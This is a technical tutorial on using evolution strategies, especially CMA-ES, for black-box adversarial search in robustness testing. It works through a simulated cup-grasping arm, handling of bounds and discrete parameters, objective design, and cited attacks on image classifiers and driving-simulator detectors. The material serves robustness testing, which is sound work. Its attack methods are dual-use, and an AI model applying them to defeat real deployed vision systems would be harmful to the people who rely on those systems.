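# Evolution strategies for black-box adversarial search: sampling, covariance adaptation, step-size control and their limits

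## Black-box robustness testing and evolution strategies

Robustness testing is the search for conditions under which a trained model fails. For example, a robot arm might pick up a cup using a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. The arm rarely drops the cup in ordinary light, but a tester wants to know whether some position and brightness of a single lamp would make the arm drop it. The tester cannot look inside the network, and can only find out by setting the lamp in a simulator, running the grasp and watching. The simulator's output does not show which way to move the lamp next. An evolution strategy is designed for this kind of search. It draws a batch of lamp settings from a probability distribution, ranks them by how badly the grasp went, shifts the distribution towards the settings that gave the worst grasps, and draws again.

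The *attack parameters* are the numbers or choices the tester may vary, here the lamp's position and its brightness. One complete setting of them is a *configuration*. The *objective* is the number the search tries to increase, and it measures how badly the model does on a configuration. For the cup it might be how far the cup slips in the gripper, with a drop counting as the maximum. (Much of the literature on optimisation minimises instead, which only changes a sign.)

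The *query budget* is the number of model evaluations or simulator runs the search may use. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, report that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so a search of a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Simulator runs are limited mainly by time. If one grasp takes thirty seconds to simulate, 1,000 grasps take a little over eight hours on one machine. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, also measures search effort in evaluations of the objective, and insists that any measure of performance account for both the number of evaluations and the objective value reached. For the same reason, a report that a method found a failure is hard to interpret unless it gives the number of queries used.

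NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an *adversarial example* as a sample whose classification an attacker can change to any class they choose, often with a minimal perturbation. The lamp example fits this definition only loosely, because moving a lamp isn't a minimal perturbation and the resulting failure is a dropped cup rather than a misclassification. For testing, a looser sense is enough, in which an adversarial example is an input or condition that someone has found by searching and on which the model fails, although a person would find the task no harder. Physical adversarial examples are well established, and those NIST lists include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier.

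### What the tester can see

A tester with *white-box* access has the model's architecture and weights, while one with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The type of output matters greatly. Some systems return scores, such as a confidence for each class, while others return only the final label or, in a robot test, only pass or fail. Commercial services often fall in between. In the examples that Ilyas and colleagues give, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for some of the top classes, and those scores did not sum to one, while Google Photos showed labels without scores.

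An evolution strategy that works from rankings can handle odd scores, because it needs only the order of the configurations, from better to worse for the model. Pass-or-fail results are harder to use, since there is nothing to rank if the cup is lifted safely under all ten lamp settings in a batch. Ilyas and colleagues get around this by randomly perturbing each candidate image many times and averaging how highly the wrong label ranks, which turns a yes-or-no answer into a graded one. This takes far more queries. In their experiments, the median search needed 11,550 queries with full scores and about 2.7 million with only the top label. A tester with a simulator is often better off, since the simulator can record slip, grip force or the distance to a collision even when the model returns no scores.

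With white-box access, a tester can use a gradient attack, which calculates how to change the input instead of finding out by trial. The gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the objective changes as that number increases. One backward pass through a neural network computes the whole gradient, however many pixels the image has. The Fast Gradient Sign Method then moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the model do worse. Projected gradient descent repeats such steps and, after each one, brings the image back inside the set of allowed perturbations. Both methods need the model's weights and an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the attack parameters to the objective. In the cup test, that chain runs from the lamp through a renderer, a camera image, the network, the motion of the arm and the physics of contact. If any of these steps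 lacks a usable derivative, the tester still faces a black-box problem, even with all the network's weights.

A tester without access to a gradient can train a substitute network, attack it and try the resulting examples on the original, though Ilyas and colleagues note that such examples do not always transfer, especially when the attack aims at one particular wrong label. Another option is to estimate the gradient by changing each attack parameter slightly in turn and measuring the effect. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a single estimate takes about 268,000 such changes, and earlier attacks of these two kinds needed on the order of millions of queries. In the cup test, the lamp has only three coordinates and a brightness, so an estimate takes four changes and one unperturbed run. The method therefore needs few queries there, but its slope estimates are unreliable because contact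 is abrupt. Two nearly identical lamp settings may give exactly the same slip, or one may end in a drop and the other not.

### Hills, and a cloud of samples to climb them

The objective, plotted over all the lamp settings, forms a landscape. Suppose two of the settings are hilltops. In one, a low lamp on the left dazzles the camera, and the arm fumbles the cup but keeps hold of it. In the other, a dim lamp behind the gripper casts a shadow over the handle, and the cup falls. The first setting is a *local optimum*, better for the tester's purpose than every setting near it but not the best overall. The second is the *global optimum* if no other setting beats it. A landscape with several separate hills is *multimodal*.

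Hansen does not make finding the global optimum the stated aim, because it is often neither feasible nor relevant in practice. This suits a tester who needs one failure to show the engineers, since any hill high enough to include a dropped cup will do. It is riskier for a tester who intends to report that the arm is safe, because a search that settled on the left-hand hill would find no dropped cup and so support a false report.

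Evolution strategies in continuous spaces usually draw their candidates from a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution. With two attack parameters, say the lamp's distance and its brightness, the draws look like a cloud of dots on a sheet of paper. The cloud has a centre (the mean) and a width. It may also have a tilt, which expresses correlation between the two parameters. The tilt can matter a good deal. A small lamp twice as far away must be four times as bright to throw the same light on the cup, so if glare causes the failure, the bad settings lie along a narrow strip on which distance and brightness rise together. An untilted cloud long enough to reach along the strip puts many of its dots to either side of it, and a tilted one can lie along it. In symbols, a candidate configuration x is

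x = m + σ · y, with y drawn from N(0, C)

where m is the mean, σ is the *step size* that sets the overall width, and N(0, C) is a Gaussian centred on zero whose shape and tilt come from the *covariance matrix* C. For two parameters C contains three separate numbers, a variance for each parameter and one covariance between them, and the dots of equal density form an ellipse. Hansen gives two reasons for preferring the Gaussian. Among all distributions with the same variances and covariances it has the largest entropy, which means that it builds in the fewest further assumptions, and it does not favour the directions of the coordinate axes.

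### From a wind tunnel to neural networks

Evolution strategies began as rules for running physical experiments. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them as students at the Technical University of Berlin. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, date the decisive trial, on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, to June 1964. The experimenters changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then kept the new setting if it was no worse than the old one and otherwise went back. The measurements were noisy and there seemed to be several optima, but this procedure beat both adjusting one variable at a time and a stepwise gradient method.

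*A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* reports that Schwefel's adviser set him three questions for his diploma thesis, due on 15 March 1965: whether the strategy beats classical methods when there are many variables, how it behaves under noise, and whether any theory justifies mixing large, medium and small steps. The first two could also be asked about black-box testing today. Schwefel also found that, with steps on a discrete grid, the process could get stuck at a point whose immediate neighbours were all worse, because the longer step it needed was improbable or impossible. This led to continuous variables and Gaussian steps, which Rechenberg analysed in a dissertation completed in 1971 and published in 1973.

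During the 1970s Schwefel moved from one parent and one offspring to whole populations. One version discarded all the parents in every generation, even those better than any of their offspring. Critics thought this the height of nonsense, by Beyer and Schwefel's account. Schwefel did it because discarding the parents helps the step size adapt, and because many processors could one day evaluate a whole generation in parallel. Parallel evaluation seemed fanciful then, but it is now an everyday consideration for anyone who runs simulators on a cluster. He also studied sampling from a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix as early as 1975, but weak computers, limited theory and the habit of using very small populations left it mostly unused.

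The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier set out in full in 2001, provided a practical way to learn the tilt of the search distribution. It adapts the mean, the step size and the covariance matrix together. In *The Modular CMA-ES*, de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026) rank it among the most widely used algorithms for continuous black-box optimisation. They also show that the name now covers many different algorithms. Their software splits the method into fourteen interchangeable parts, which combine into 14,859,936 variants even before numerical settings are chosen, and an experiment on "CMA-ES" tests one of these variants.

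A second line of work, natural evolution strategies (NES), started from mathematics. Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul, Jan Peters and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced NES in 2008, and a journal version followed in 2014. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) derives the method from first principles. The method maintains a search distribution and moves it towards higher expected fitness (the objective value) along the natural gradient, an ascent direction that does not depend on how the distribution is parameterized.

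In December 2017, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues brought evolution strategies to neural network testing in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, which used NES to attack image classifiers, including Google's commercial one. By 2019 other groups had tried CMA-ES for the same purpose. Unlike CMA-ES, the 2017 attack keeps the cloud of samples round and its width fixed. It moves only the centre, by projected gradient descent on a gradient estimated from the samples. Its success is evidence that sampling around the current image works, but not that adapting the cloud's shape, the most complex part of CMA-ES, is useful.

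### Genetic algorithms and pure random search

Genetic algorithms were developed at about the same time in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and draw on the same biology. The classic form encodes each configuration as a string of bits, picks parents according to their fitness, and crosses two parents to make two offspring, with occasional random bit flips. The usual explanation for why this works is that crossing combines good pieces from different parents. An evolution strategy works directly on the numerical variables. It changes each one by a Gaussian amount, keeps a fixed number of the best candidates, and, in modern forms, averages them into one new centre. Beyer and Schwefel argue that this averaging preserves what the survivors have in common and cancels much of what was harmful in each, which is roughly the opposite of the usual explanation for crossing in genetic algorithms.

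If a genetic algorithm stores a lamp angle as an eight-bit number, the small move from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, so neighbouring angles can be far apart in its search space. Better encodings reduce this problem, and many later genetic algorithms use real numbers directly. Genetic algorithms can have the advantage when the attack parameters are discrete choices, such as which of twelve mugs stands on the table. Gradually shrinking an evolution strategy's step size is then of little use, because there are no small changes between one mug and another.

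An evolution strategy adapts the distribution it samples from, whereas the classic genetic algorithm keeps its mutation rate constant. Pure random search draws every configuration independently from one fixed distribution. Beyer and Schwefel complain that opponents of the early evolution strategies confused them with pure random search and took "mutation" to mean blind trial.

Random search is a serious rival to evolution strategies when failures are common. If a fraction p of its draws fail, it needs 1/p queries on average to find the first failure. When one lamp setting in a hundred makes the arm drop the cup, that is 100 grasps, and 300 grasps give a 95% chance of at least one drop. A more elaborate method can save very little in this case, and random search also gives an unbiased estimate of p, which a search that concentrates on failures does not. When one setting in a million fails,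 random search needs a million grasps on average, which exceeds most query budgets. An adaptive search can then do far better, but only if the objective separates the harmless settings usefully, so that settings that make the cup slip more tend to be closer to ones that make it drop. If the objective is flat everywhere except at the failure itself, the ranking of samples is random and the search distribution drifts without direction.

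Easy failures occur in practice. NIST describes a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

The case for evolution strategies in robustness testing therefore depends on whether adapting a population's distribution finds more failures than simpler search does with the same number of queries. An evolution strategy always uses some of its queries to learn the distribution before that learning improves the search, so the right choice may differ between a tester with 200 simulator runs and one with 200,000.

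## Turning attack parameters into a search space

An evolution strategy searches over lists of numbers, so the tester first has to describe the lamp, the camera or the choice of mug as such a list, set limits on each entry, and define a score for the outcome. Some entries may not need this kind of search, because a gradient may be available for them. Work on physical attacks often uses black-box search because a simulator or renderer is "non-differentiable". That word covers four situations, and an evolution strategy is more useful in some than in others.

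### What "non-differentiable" can mean

The gradient may exist but be inaccessible to the attacker. This happens with a commercial classifier that returns only scores or labels, or a simulator whose physics is smooth but whose code returns images without derivatives. In either case, the attacker can use an evolution strategy or estimate the gradient from queries. With the simulator, a programmer may also be able to expose the derivatives.

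In other cases there is no gradient to find. The pixel column where a patch begins and the choice among twelve mugs can't change by tiny amounts. The output can also jump while the parameter moves smoothly. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter point out in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (2023) that turning an object slightly out of the image plane can expose some background and change the pixels sharply. An evolution strategy handles jumps well, since it can rank ten lamp settings whether or not the objective is continuous between them. Discrete parameters are harder because a Gaussian produces real numbers, so the attack needs a rule for converting a value such as 6.4 into one of the twelve mugs.

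A gradient can also exist and be useless. For example, f(x) = x + 0.3 sin(20x) climbs steadily except for small ripples. Its derivative, 1 + 6 cos(20x), is negative over about 45% of the line, so a gradient step from any of those points goes the wrong way. Ten samples drawn with σ = 1 still rank in roughly the right order, because the ripples change each value by at most 0.3. Sampling therefore helps when the samples are spread wider than the ripples, but not on a flat stretch wider than that spread, where they all score the same.

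Finally, computing the gradient may take too much memory. A backward pass reuses the intermediate results of the forward computation, so the computer must store or recompute them. If each of 1,000 simulation steps produces 500 megabytes of these results, storing them all takes 500 gigabytes. An evolution strategy avoids this by running the simulation forwards and keeping only the score, though it needs many more runs. Alternatively, saving the simulator's state at every 32nd step and recomputing the steps in between cuts the total to about 16 gigabytes plus the saved states, but adds roughly one forward run. A renderer that uses less memory can also help. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, count high memory use among the drawbacks of neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a neural network, and instead render with 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many translucent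 blobs.

### Sampling and gradients combined

Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether sampling and gradients work better together. Their method, alternating sampling and descent (ASD), draws candidates from a Gaussian and takes a few gradient steps on each candidate's differentiable parameters. It then scores the candidates and recomputes the Gaussian's mean and covariance from the best ones. They tested it on 56 three-dimensional models of traffic signs, using a differentiable renderer and a small classifier with 95% accuracy on ordinary test images. One experiment varied seven attack parameters, which set the camera's pose and the light's position. Another varied seventeen, adding the light's colour and the sign's material. Each parameter could move by up to 20% of its range.

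The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the worst scenes that each search found, so a lower number means a stronger search.

| Search | Evaluations | Accuracy, 7 parameters | Accuracy, 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| CMA-ES | 225 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Random starts with gradient steps | 225 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| ASD | 225 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Grid search | about 16,300 | 0.35 | not run |
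| Grid with gradient steps | about 15,300 | 0.27 | not run |

With equal budgets, CMA-ES beat random search but lost to random starts followed by gradient steps, and by a wider margin with seventeen parameters. The gradients were evidently useful even though the landscape was discontinuous. But the differences are small. Venkatesh and colleagues tested on one held-out scene configuration per sign, so a gap of 0.07 corresponds to about four signs. The grid results matter more to a tester because a short search can overstate robustness. Accuracy was 0.53 after 225 evaluations, but a search about seventy times as long brought the same classifier down to 0.35.

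They then retrained the classifier on the failures that each method found. With seven parameters, classifiers trained on CMA-ES or ASD failures scored 0.89 under the strongest grid attack, against 0.45 for one trained on randomly rendered extra images. With seventeen parameters, training on ASD failures scored 0.63, against 0.55 for random starts with gradients and 0.38 for CMA-ES, but the attack in that comparison was also ASD. When the attack was random starts with gradients, training on failures from that method matched ASD training at 0.73, and CMA-ES training scored 0.64.

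A second set of experiments added small patches to images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Gradients are available for a patch's colours but not for its location. ASD used sampling for the location and gradients for the colours, and the model's accuracy was 0.22 after about 50 evaluations. CMA-ES had to search over location and colours together, and accuracy was 0.52. Much of that gap comes from the experimental setup, which gave CMA-ES many parameters that gradients could have optimised with little computation.

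### Gradients inside photorealistic simulators

Recent software further weakens the case for searching without gradients. Many driving simulators are built on Unreal Engine, a game engine that provides no derivatives. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, present UNDREAM, which pairs Unreal with Mitsuba, a renderer that does provide derivatives. Unreal renders the scene and the vision model processes the images. UNDREAM then rebuilds the object and camera positions in Mitsuba, passes the gradient back through Mitsuba to the object's surface texture, and puts the altered texture back into Unreal for the next round. With no limit on changes to the texture, attacks of this kind cut a model's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5% on the scenes supplied with the software.

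The system uses the gradient to optimise only the texture, and the user sets the weather, lighting and camera path by hand. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system with the same limitation. It offers ten objects with their scenes, nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four gradient methods and three object detectors, or 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues optimised a separate texture for each of 100 combinations, chosen so that every option appeared about equally often. The object explained about 22% of the variation in success and the camera path about 10%, while the other factors each explained less. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with a static raised camera but in only 20% with a camera flying past.

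Weather made no significant difference when each texture was optimised for its own weather, but a further test with one car suggests that weather is still worth searching over. A random, unoptimised pattern had no effect on detection at clear noon, but the car's detection score fell from 1.00 to 0.10 or less in five of the nine conditions. An evolution strategy could look for such conditions. The systems suggest using gradients for the texture and sampling for its surroundings, a division like ASD's. This division isn't fixed, since the renderer in the traffic-sign study also supplied gradients for light and camera. Lou and colleagues report that early work on car camouflage used a genetic algorithm or trained a network to imitate the renderer, and that later work moved to differentiable renderers.

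### Choosing and rescaling the parameters

Suppose the tester of the cup-grasping arm has no usable gradient and chooses two attack parameters, the position of a single lamp along a rail and its brightness. The rail runs from 60 cm left of the cup to 60 cm right, and the lamp can give between 100 and 6,400 lumens. These ranges determine what the tester can learn from a failure. Venkatesh and colleagues restricted their camera angles to those a car would meet on a road, because an engineer learns very little from finding that a sign is unreadable from directly above.

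A round cloud of width 1 in these raw units would shift the lamp by about a centimetre and its brightness by about one lumen. The brightness would barely change over a whole search. CMA-ES can learn that the two scales differ, but it spends queries doing so. A better start is to rescale both parameters so that one unit makes a comparable difference to the scene:

x₁ = position / 20 cm, x₂ = log₂(intensity / 800 lumens)

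Both coordinates now run from −3 to 3. The logarithm makes each one-unit increase in x₂ double the light. Without it, an increase of 100 lumens would double the light at 100 lumens but hardly alter the picture at 6,300.

The search starts with the mean at m = (0, 0), which is a lamp in the middle of the rail at 800 lumens. The step size is σ = 1 and the covariance matrix C is the identity, so the cloud of samples is round. About two thirds of the first draws place the lamp within 20 cm of the middle, and about two thirds set its brightness between 400 and 1,600 lumens. Only about one draw in 185 falls outside the bounds.

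### Bounds and angles

Bounds matter more as the samples get closer to them. If the mean of x₁ has moved to 2.5 and σ is still 1, 31% of draws land beyond 3, where there is no rail.

*Clipping* moves every draw above 3 back to 3. Almost a third of the candidates then share one lamp position, so their ranking can't reflect differences in that parameter. If the strategy updates from the clipped values, which average 2.3, the search mean drifts inwards even when the ranking is random, and the sampling distribution narrows. Updating from the original draws removes this inward pull, but the mean can then drift off the rail because draws of 3.2 and 5 put the lamp in the same place.

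*Resampling* discards any draw outside the bounds and draws again. The discarded draws never reach the simulator, so they use no queries, and no candidates pile up on the bound. However, resampling shifts the average draw further inward, to 2.0. It also scales badly, since only one draw in forty would be acceptable if ten parameters were each this close to a bound.

A *tanh mapping* lets the search run over an unbounded number u and computes x = 3 tanh(u/3), which lies strictly between −3 and 3. Near the centre, a step in u produces almost the same step in x. Around x = 2.5, the step in x is only about 0.3 times as large, and moving u one standard deviation either way gives x = 2.10 and x = 2.73, so the samples are compressed and spread unevenly around 2.5. An optimum exactly on the bound corresponds to an infinite u, so the search can keep moving u outward indefinitely for tiny gains. The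 mapping also narrows the initial spread of samples, because three standard deviations now reach only to 2.28, or 46 cm along the rail.

A *penalty* method evaluates the nearest allowed setting and subtracts an amount that grows with the distance to it. *CMA-ES with Margin* (Hamano and Nomura, 2022) uses the squared distance divided by the number of parameters, which is 0.16/2 = 0.08 for a draw at (3.4, 0). The Gaussian keeps its shape, and only the ranking of the candidates changes. How much 0.08 matters depends on the objective's scale. It decides the order if the candidates' scores differ by 0.01 but has little effect if they differ by 1.

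For two parameters, resampling is simple and fast enough. If the mean keeps moving toward a bound, the tester should check whether that bound is a real limit or a guess.

An angle that covers a full turn needs no bounds, but its values jump from 360° back to 0°, which can make averages wrong. For example, camera directions of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but their ordinary average is 180°, on the opposite side of the scene. The simplest fix is to let the search variable run past 360°, so that 10° becomes 370°, and to wrap it only when setting the camera. The average is then 360°, which is correct. This works while the cloud of candidates is much narrower than a full turn. In a wider cloud, candidates a full turn apart describe the same view, but their average may describe a different one.

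The alternative is to search over a point (a, b) in the plane and use only its direction to set the camera angle. This removes the seam but adds a parameter. The point's distance from the origin has no effect on the scene, and near the origin a tiny step can change the camera angle by up to 180 degrees.

### Parameters that come in whole numbers or kinds

The obvious way to include a discrete parameter is to round a continuous search variable, but the search can then stop trying some of the parameter's values. For example, a window blind might be open when the variable v exceeds 0.5 and closed otherwise. While v varies widely, both states appear. But the step size tends to shrink as the search converges on the lamp's position, which also reduces the spread of v. Once v has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an open blind appears about once in 3.5 million draws, so the search will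 almost certainly miss the worst failure if that failure requires an open blind.

Hansen's earlier remedy added random whole-number jumps to some candidates, but he says it doesn't suit yes-or-no parameters or those with fewer than ten values. Hamano and Nomura investigated why and found that the mean of a yes-or-no variable can drift so far from the threshold that a jump of one unit no longer crosses it. Adding bounds with a penalty kept the mean closer, but the candidates that had jumped then incurred such large penalties that they dropped out of the better half, so the update ignored them.

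CMA-ES with margin guarantees each discrete parameter a minimum probability α of taking another value. For a binary parameter, it checks the probability of the rarer value after every update. If that is less than α, it moves the mean towards the threshold between the two values until the probability equals α. For parameters with more than two values, it may also widen the distribution along that axis. The default is α = 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of parameters and λ is the population size. With 40 parameters and the default population of 15, α is 1/600, which keeps the mean within about 2.9 standard deviations of the threshold.

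Hamano and Nomura compared the methods on artificial functions, with 100 runs each. On an easy function of 20 continuous and 20 yes-or-no parameters, the older version, with random jumps, succeeded in 62 runs and the version with the margin in all 100. On a harder function with 30 of each, the counts were 0 and 100. The version with the margin needed more evaluations on the easy function, with a median of 7,995 against 5,745 for the successful runs of the older version.

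Rounding a continuous value makes no sense for choosing a mug. If the twelve mugs are numbered 1 to 12, a Gaussian treats mug 6 as lying between mugs 5 and 7, although the numbering is arbitrary. Hamano, Saito and colleagues (2024) introduced CatCMA, which keeps the Gaussian for the continuous parameters and adds a table of probabilities for the categories. Each candidate takes its lamp setting from the Gaussian and its mug from the table. In its simplest form, the update moves the probabilities a fraction of the way towards the mix of mugs among the best candidates. Suppose three mugs start with a probability of one third each, and their weighted proportions among the best candidates are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. If the update moves the probabilities a tenth of the way, they become 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30.

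A lower limit on each category's probability keeps any category from vanishing. For one choice among twelve mugs, the limit is about 2.5% each, so at least 27% of candidates use a mug other than the favourite. If the limit were much higher, too many candidates with bad mugs would rank in the better half and disturb the search over lamp settings. If it were much lower, a good mug could disappear early. CatCMA draws the lamp setting and the mug independently, so it can't represent a pattern such as "glass mug with the lamp on the left, steel mug with the lamp on the right" and has to settle on one of the two.

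In *CatCMA with Margin*, Hamano, Nomura and colleagues (2025) extended the method to handle continuous, integer and categorical parameters together. They found that the older margin let integer parameters change more often again late in a search, whenever the step size grew, even though those changes no longer helped. Their version caps the rate of change unless a changed value has just appeared among the best candidates. They report better results than leading Bayesian optimisation methods, which fit a statistical model to all past evaluations and use it to choose the next one.

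All of this evidence comes from mathematical test functions, and the ranking may reverse when only a few evaluations are possible. In the 2024 experiments, Hamano and colleagues found that a Bayesian method beat CatCMA on one function when evaluations were few. They stopped that method at 400 evaluations because its calculations took so long. That overhead may be acceptable when a grasp takes thirty seconds to simulate. With only two or three categories, a tester can also run a separate search for each.

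### The objective

When every grasp in a generation succeeds, pass-or-fail results give no basis for ranking the candidates. This happens often because the objective is flat except in a few small regions where the grasp fails. The default population for two parameters is six, so if one lamp setting in a hundred makes the arm drop the cup, all six grasps succeed in 94% of generations.

A graded score gives the plateau a slope. For the lamp test, let s be how far the cup slips during the first second of the lift, in millimetres and capped at 20, and let d be 1 if the cup falls at any point and 0 otherwise. The objective is

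f = s/20 + 2d

Safe grasps score between 0 and 1, and drops score between 2 and 3 because they receive a bonus of 2. Without the bonus, a setting where the cup slips 18 mm and stays in the gripper (0.9) would outrank one where it slips 6 mm and then falls (0.3), and the search would move away from a real failure. With the bonus, the second setting scores 2.3. Any bonus above 1 has the same effect in a method that uses only the ranking, but in one that uses the raw values, a bonus of 100 would make differences in slip negligible in any generation that contained a drop.

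The graded part helps only if more slip means the arm is closer to dropping the cup. If drops have a different cause, such as the arm reaching for the cup's shadow, slip will lead the search to the wrong parameters, and the distance between gripper and handle would be a better measure.

The objective also has to exclude settings under which nobody could do the task. In the ALLUDE experiments, the detector missed the object in 14 of the 100 sampled combinations even when the object had its ordinary texture, so Phute and colleagues left these out. They also chose a detection score over the more common attack success rate, which counts every missed object as a success for the attacker. The lamp test has the same problem. At 100 lumens with the lamp 60 cm away, the camera image may be nearly black, and a dropped cup then shows only that the arm needs light. The tester can raise the lower limit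 on intensity, or reject any setting in which a person looking at the same image could not find the handle.

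## One generation: sampling, ranking and moving the mean

The lamp test now has a graded objective, so its first generation can run. CMA-ES adjusts the mean, the step size σ and the covariance matrix C in every generation, but here σ and C stay at their starting values, σ = 1 and C = I (the identity matrix), to make the movement of the mean easier to follow.

### Drawing the candidates

CMA-ES draws each of its λ candidates independently as x_i = m + σ · y_i, with y_i from N(0, C).

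A computer can easily produce independent standard normal numbers, but sampling from a tilted cloud requires correlated ones. Hansen gets them by writing C = B D² Bᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D contains the lengths of the cloud's axes and B contains their directions. The program draws a vector z from N(0, I), stretches it to Dz and rotates the result to y = BDz. If the cloud has one axis of length 2 at 45° and another of length 0.5 perpendicular to it, the draw z = (1.0, 0.5) becomes (2.0, 0.25) after stretching and (1.24, 1.59) after rotation. In the lamp's first generation C = I, so y = z.

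The default population size is

λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋

where n is the number of attack parameters and the brackets mean rounding down. Two parameters give λ = 6, ten give 10 and a hundred give 17. Because of the logarithm, even the 268,203 numbers in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would give only 41. Hansen recommends against going below the default, because very small populations perform badly. Going above it usually makes the search more robust and better at finding distant optima, though slower to converge.

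### The lamp's first six grasps

Suppose the first six draws produce the following grasps, sorted from most slip to least. A positive first coordinate puts the lamp to the right of the cup. No cup falls, so the objective is the slip divided by 20 mm.

| Rank | Draw | Lamp position | Lumens | Slip | Objective | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.8) | 20 cm right | 1,390 | 9.0 mm | 0.45 | 0.637 |
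| 2 | (0.5, 1.2) | 10 cm right | 1,840 | 7.2 mm | 0.36 | 0.285 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.2) | 30 cm right | 920 | 6.0 mm | 0.30 | 0.078 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.4) | 12 cm left | 1,060 | 3.0 mm | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1.0, −0.9) | 20 cm left | 430 | 1.4 mm | 0.07 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.2, −1.1) | 4 cm right | 370 | 0.8 mm | 0.04 | 0 |

Only the better half of the candidates count towards the new mean, so μ = ⌊λ/2⌋ = 3. Their weights start from

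w′_i = ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i

which gives 1.253, 0.560 and 0.154. Dividing by their sum, 1.967, gives the weights in the table. The new mean is the weighted average of the three best draws:

m = 0.637 · (1.0, 0.8) + 0.285 · (0.5, 1.2) + 0.078 · (1.5, 0.2) ≈ (0.90, 0.87)

The centre of the search has moved from 800 lumens in the middle of the rail to about 1,460 lumens, 18 cm to the right. The next six draws will scatter around that point.

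The exact weights matter fairly little. Equal weights of one third would give a mean of (1.00, 0.73), and linear weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, which Hansen considers a simple and reasonable choice, would give (0.92, 0.83). *Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that the choice was not crucial in practice as long as the weights depended on rank and decreased from best to worst.

Averaging several candidates also makes the move less random than jumping straight to the best one. Hansen measures this with the variance effective selection mass,

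μ_eff = 1 / Σ w_i²

which is about 2.03 here. It would be 3 with equal weights and 1 if only the best draw counted. If the ranking were pure chance, the mean would have no preferred direction, and each coordinate of its move would have a standard deviation of σ/√μ_eff, or 0.70. Jumping to a single candidate would give 1.

Even so, the move from (0, 0) to (0.90, 0.87) is 1.25 long, and a random ranking would move the mean at least that far about one time in five. A single generation is therefore weak evidence of where the arm fails. Over many generations, a real slope keeps moving the mean in the same direction, while random moves mostly cancel out. CMA-ES uses this difference to set the step size.

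Noise in the simulator adds to the randomness. If the same lamp setting gives 6 mm of slip on one run and 8 mm on the next, some of the ranking reflects the noise. The general update allows for this with a learning rate c_m, normally 1:

m ← m + c_m · Σ w_i (x_(i) − m)

where x_(i) is the candidate ranked i-th. With c_m = 0.5 and σ doubled, the candidates spread twice as far apart, so their true differences in slip are usually larger compared with the noise, while the mean moves about as far as before.

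CMA-ES never evaluates the mean, so the lamp setting (0.90, 0.87) is untested and could be harmless if it lies between two separate regions of failure. The standard version also discards each generation's candidates after the update. A tester who wants a failure to show the engineers should therefore save every configuration that makes the arm drop the cup, along with its simulator settings.

### Using only the order

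The objective affects the update only through the sorting. If the tester replaced f with f³, or measured the slip in inches, the order would stay the same, and with the same random numbers every later generation would be identical. The tester has to decide that 10 mm of slip is worse than 5 mm, but not whether it is twice as bad. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) point out in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* that this kind of invariance extends a result on one objective to a whole class of objectives.

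Ranking also limits the influence of a bad measurement. Suppose a glitch in the physics engine gives the fourth grasp a slip of 4,000 mm and nothing caps the value. That candidate would rank first with a weight of 0.637, and the new mean would be (−0.06, 0.58). If the weights were proportional to slip, it would receive more than 99% of the total weight, and the mean would land almost exactly on it. Ranking gives only partial protection in such a small population, but with λ = 24 the top weight falls to 0.245.

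The same limit applies to real discoveries. If the top-ranked grasp had ended in a dropped cup, its objective would have risen from 0.45 to 2.45, but the new mean would be the same because that candidate was already first. Ranking also ignores whether the best candidate was ahead by 5 mm or 0.01 mm. Because it compares candidates only within a generation, the best of a poor batch still gets the top weight, even if every candidate in the previous batch was better.

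When candidates tie, a sorting routine may leave them in the order they were drawn, and the mean then moves as if that order mattered. Ollivier and colleagues instead average the weights over all possible orderings of the tied candidates. If all six grasps were equally safe, each would get a weight of one sixth and the mean would move to (0.27, 0.10). This move is still random, but its typical size is 0.41 per coordinate instead of 0.70. With one drop and five tied safe grasps, the drop would keep its weight of 0.637 and the safe grasps would share the rest. Hansen mentions increasing the step size when values tie, but he regards a flat objective mainly as a reason to stop and redesign the objective.

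### People as the judges

An algorithm that needs only a ranking can get it from people, who are often better at saying which of two images looks more natural than at scoring either one. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) used this idea to build an attack in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. Most research on adversarial images uses a formula to measure how much an image has changed, such as the sum of the absolute pixel differences (the L1 norm), but these formulas match human perception poorly. Salamati and colleagues instead asked a person which images looked most like the original.

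In each generation, CMA-ES produced a set of altered images, and the classifier labelled them. The program blacked out every image that still received the original label. A person compared the remaining images with the original and picked the K most similar, and CMA-ES updated its distribution from those picks. The attack used only the classifier's labels, not its scores or gradients.

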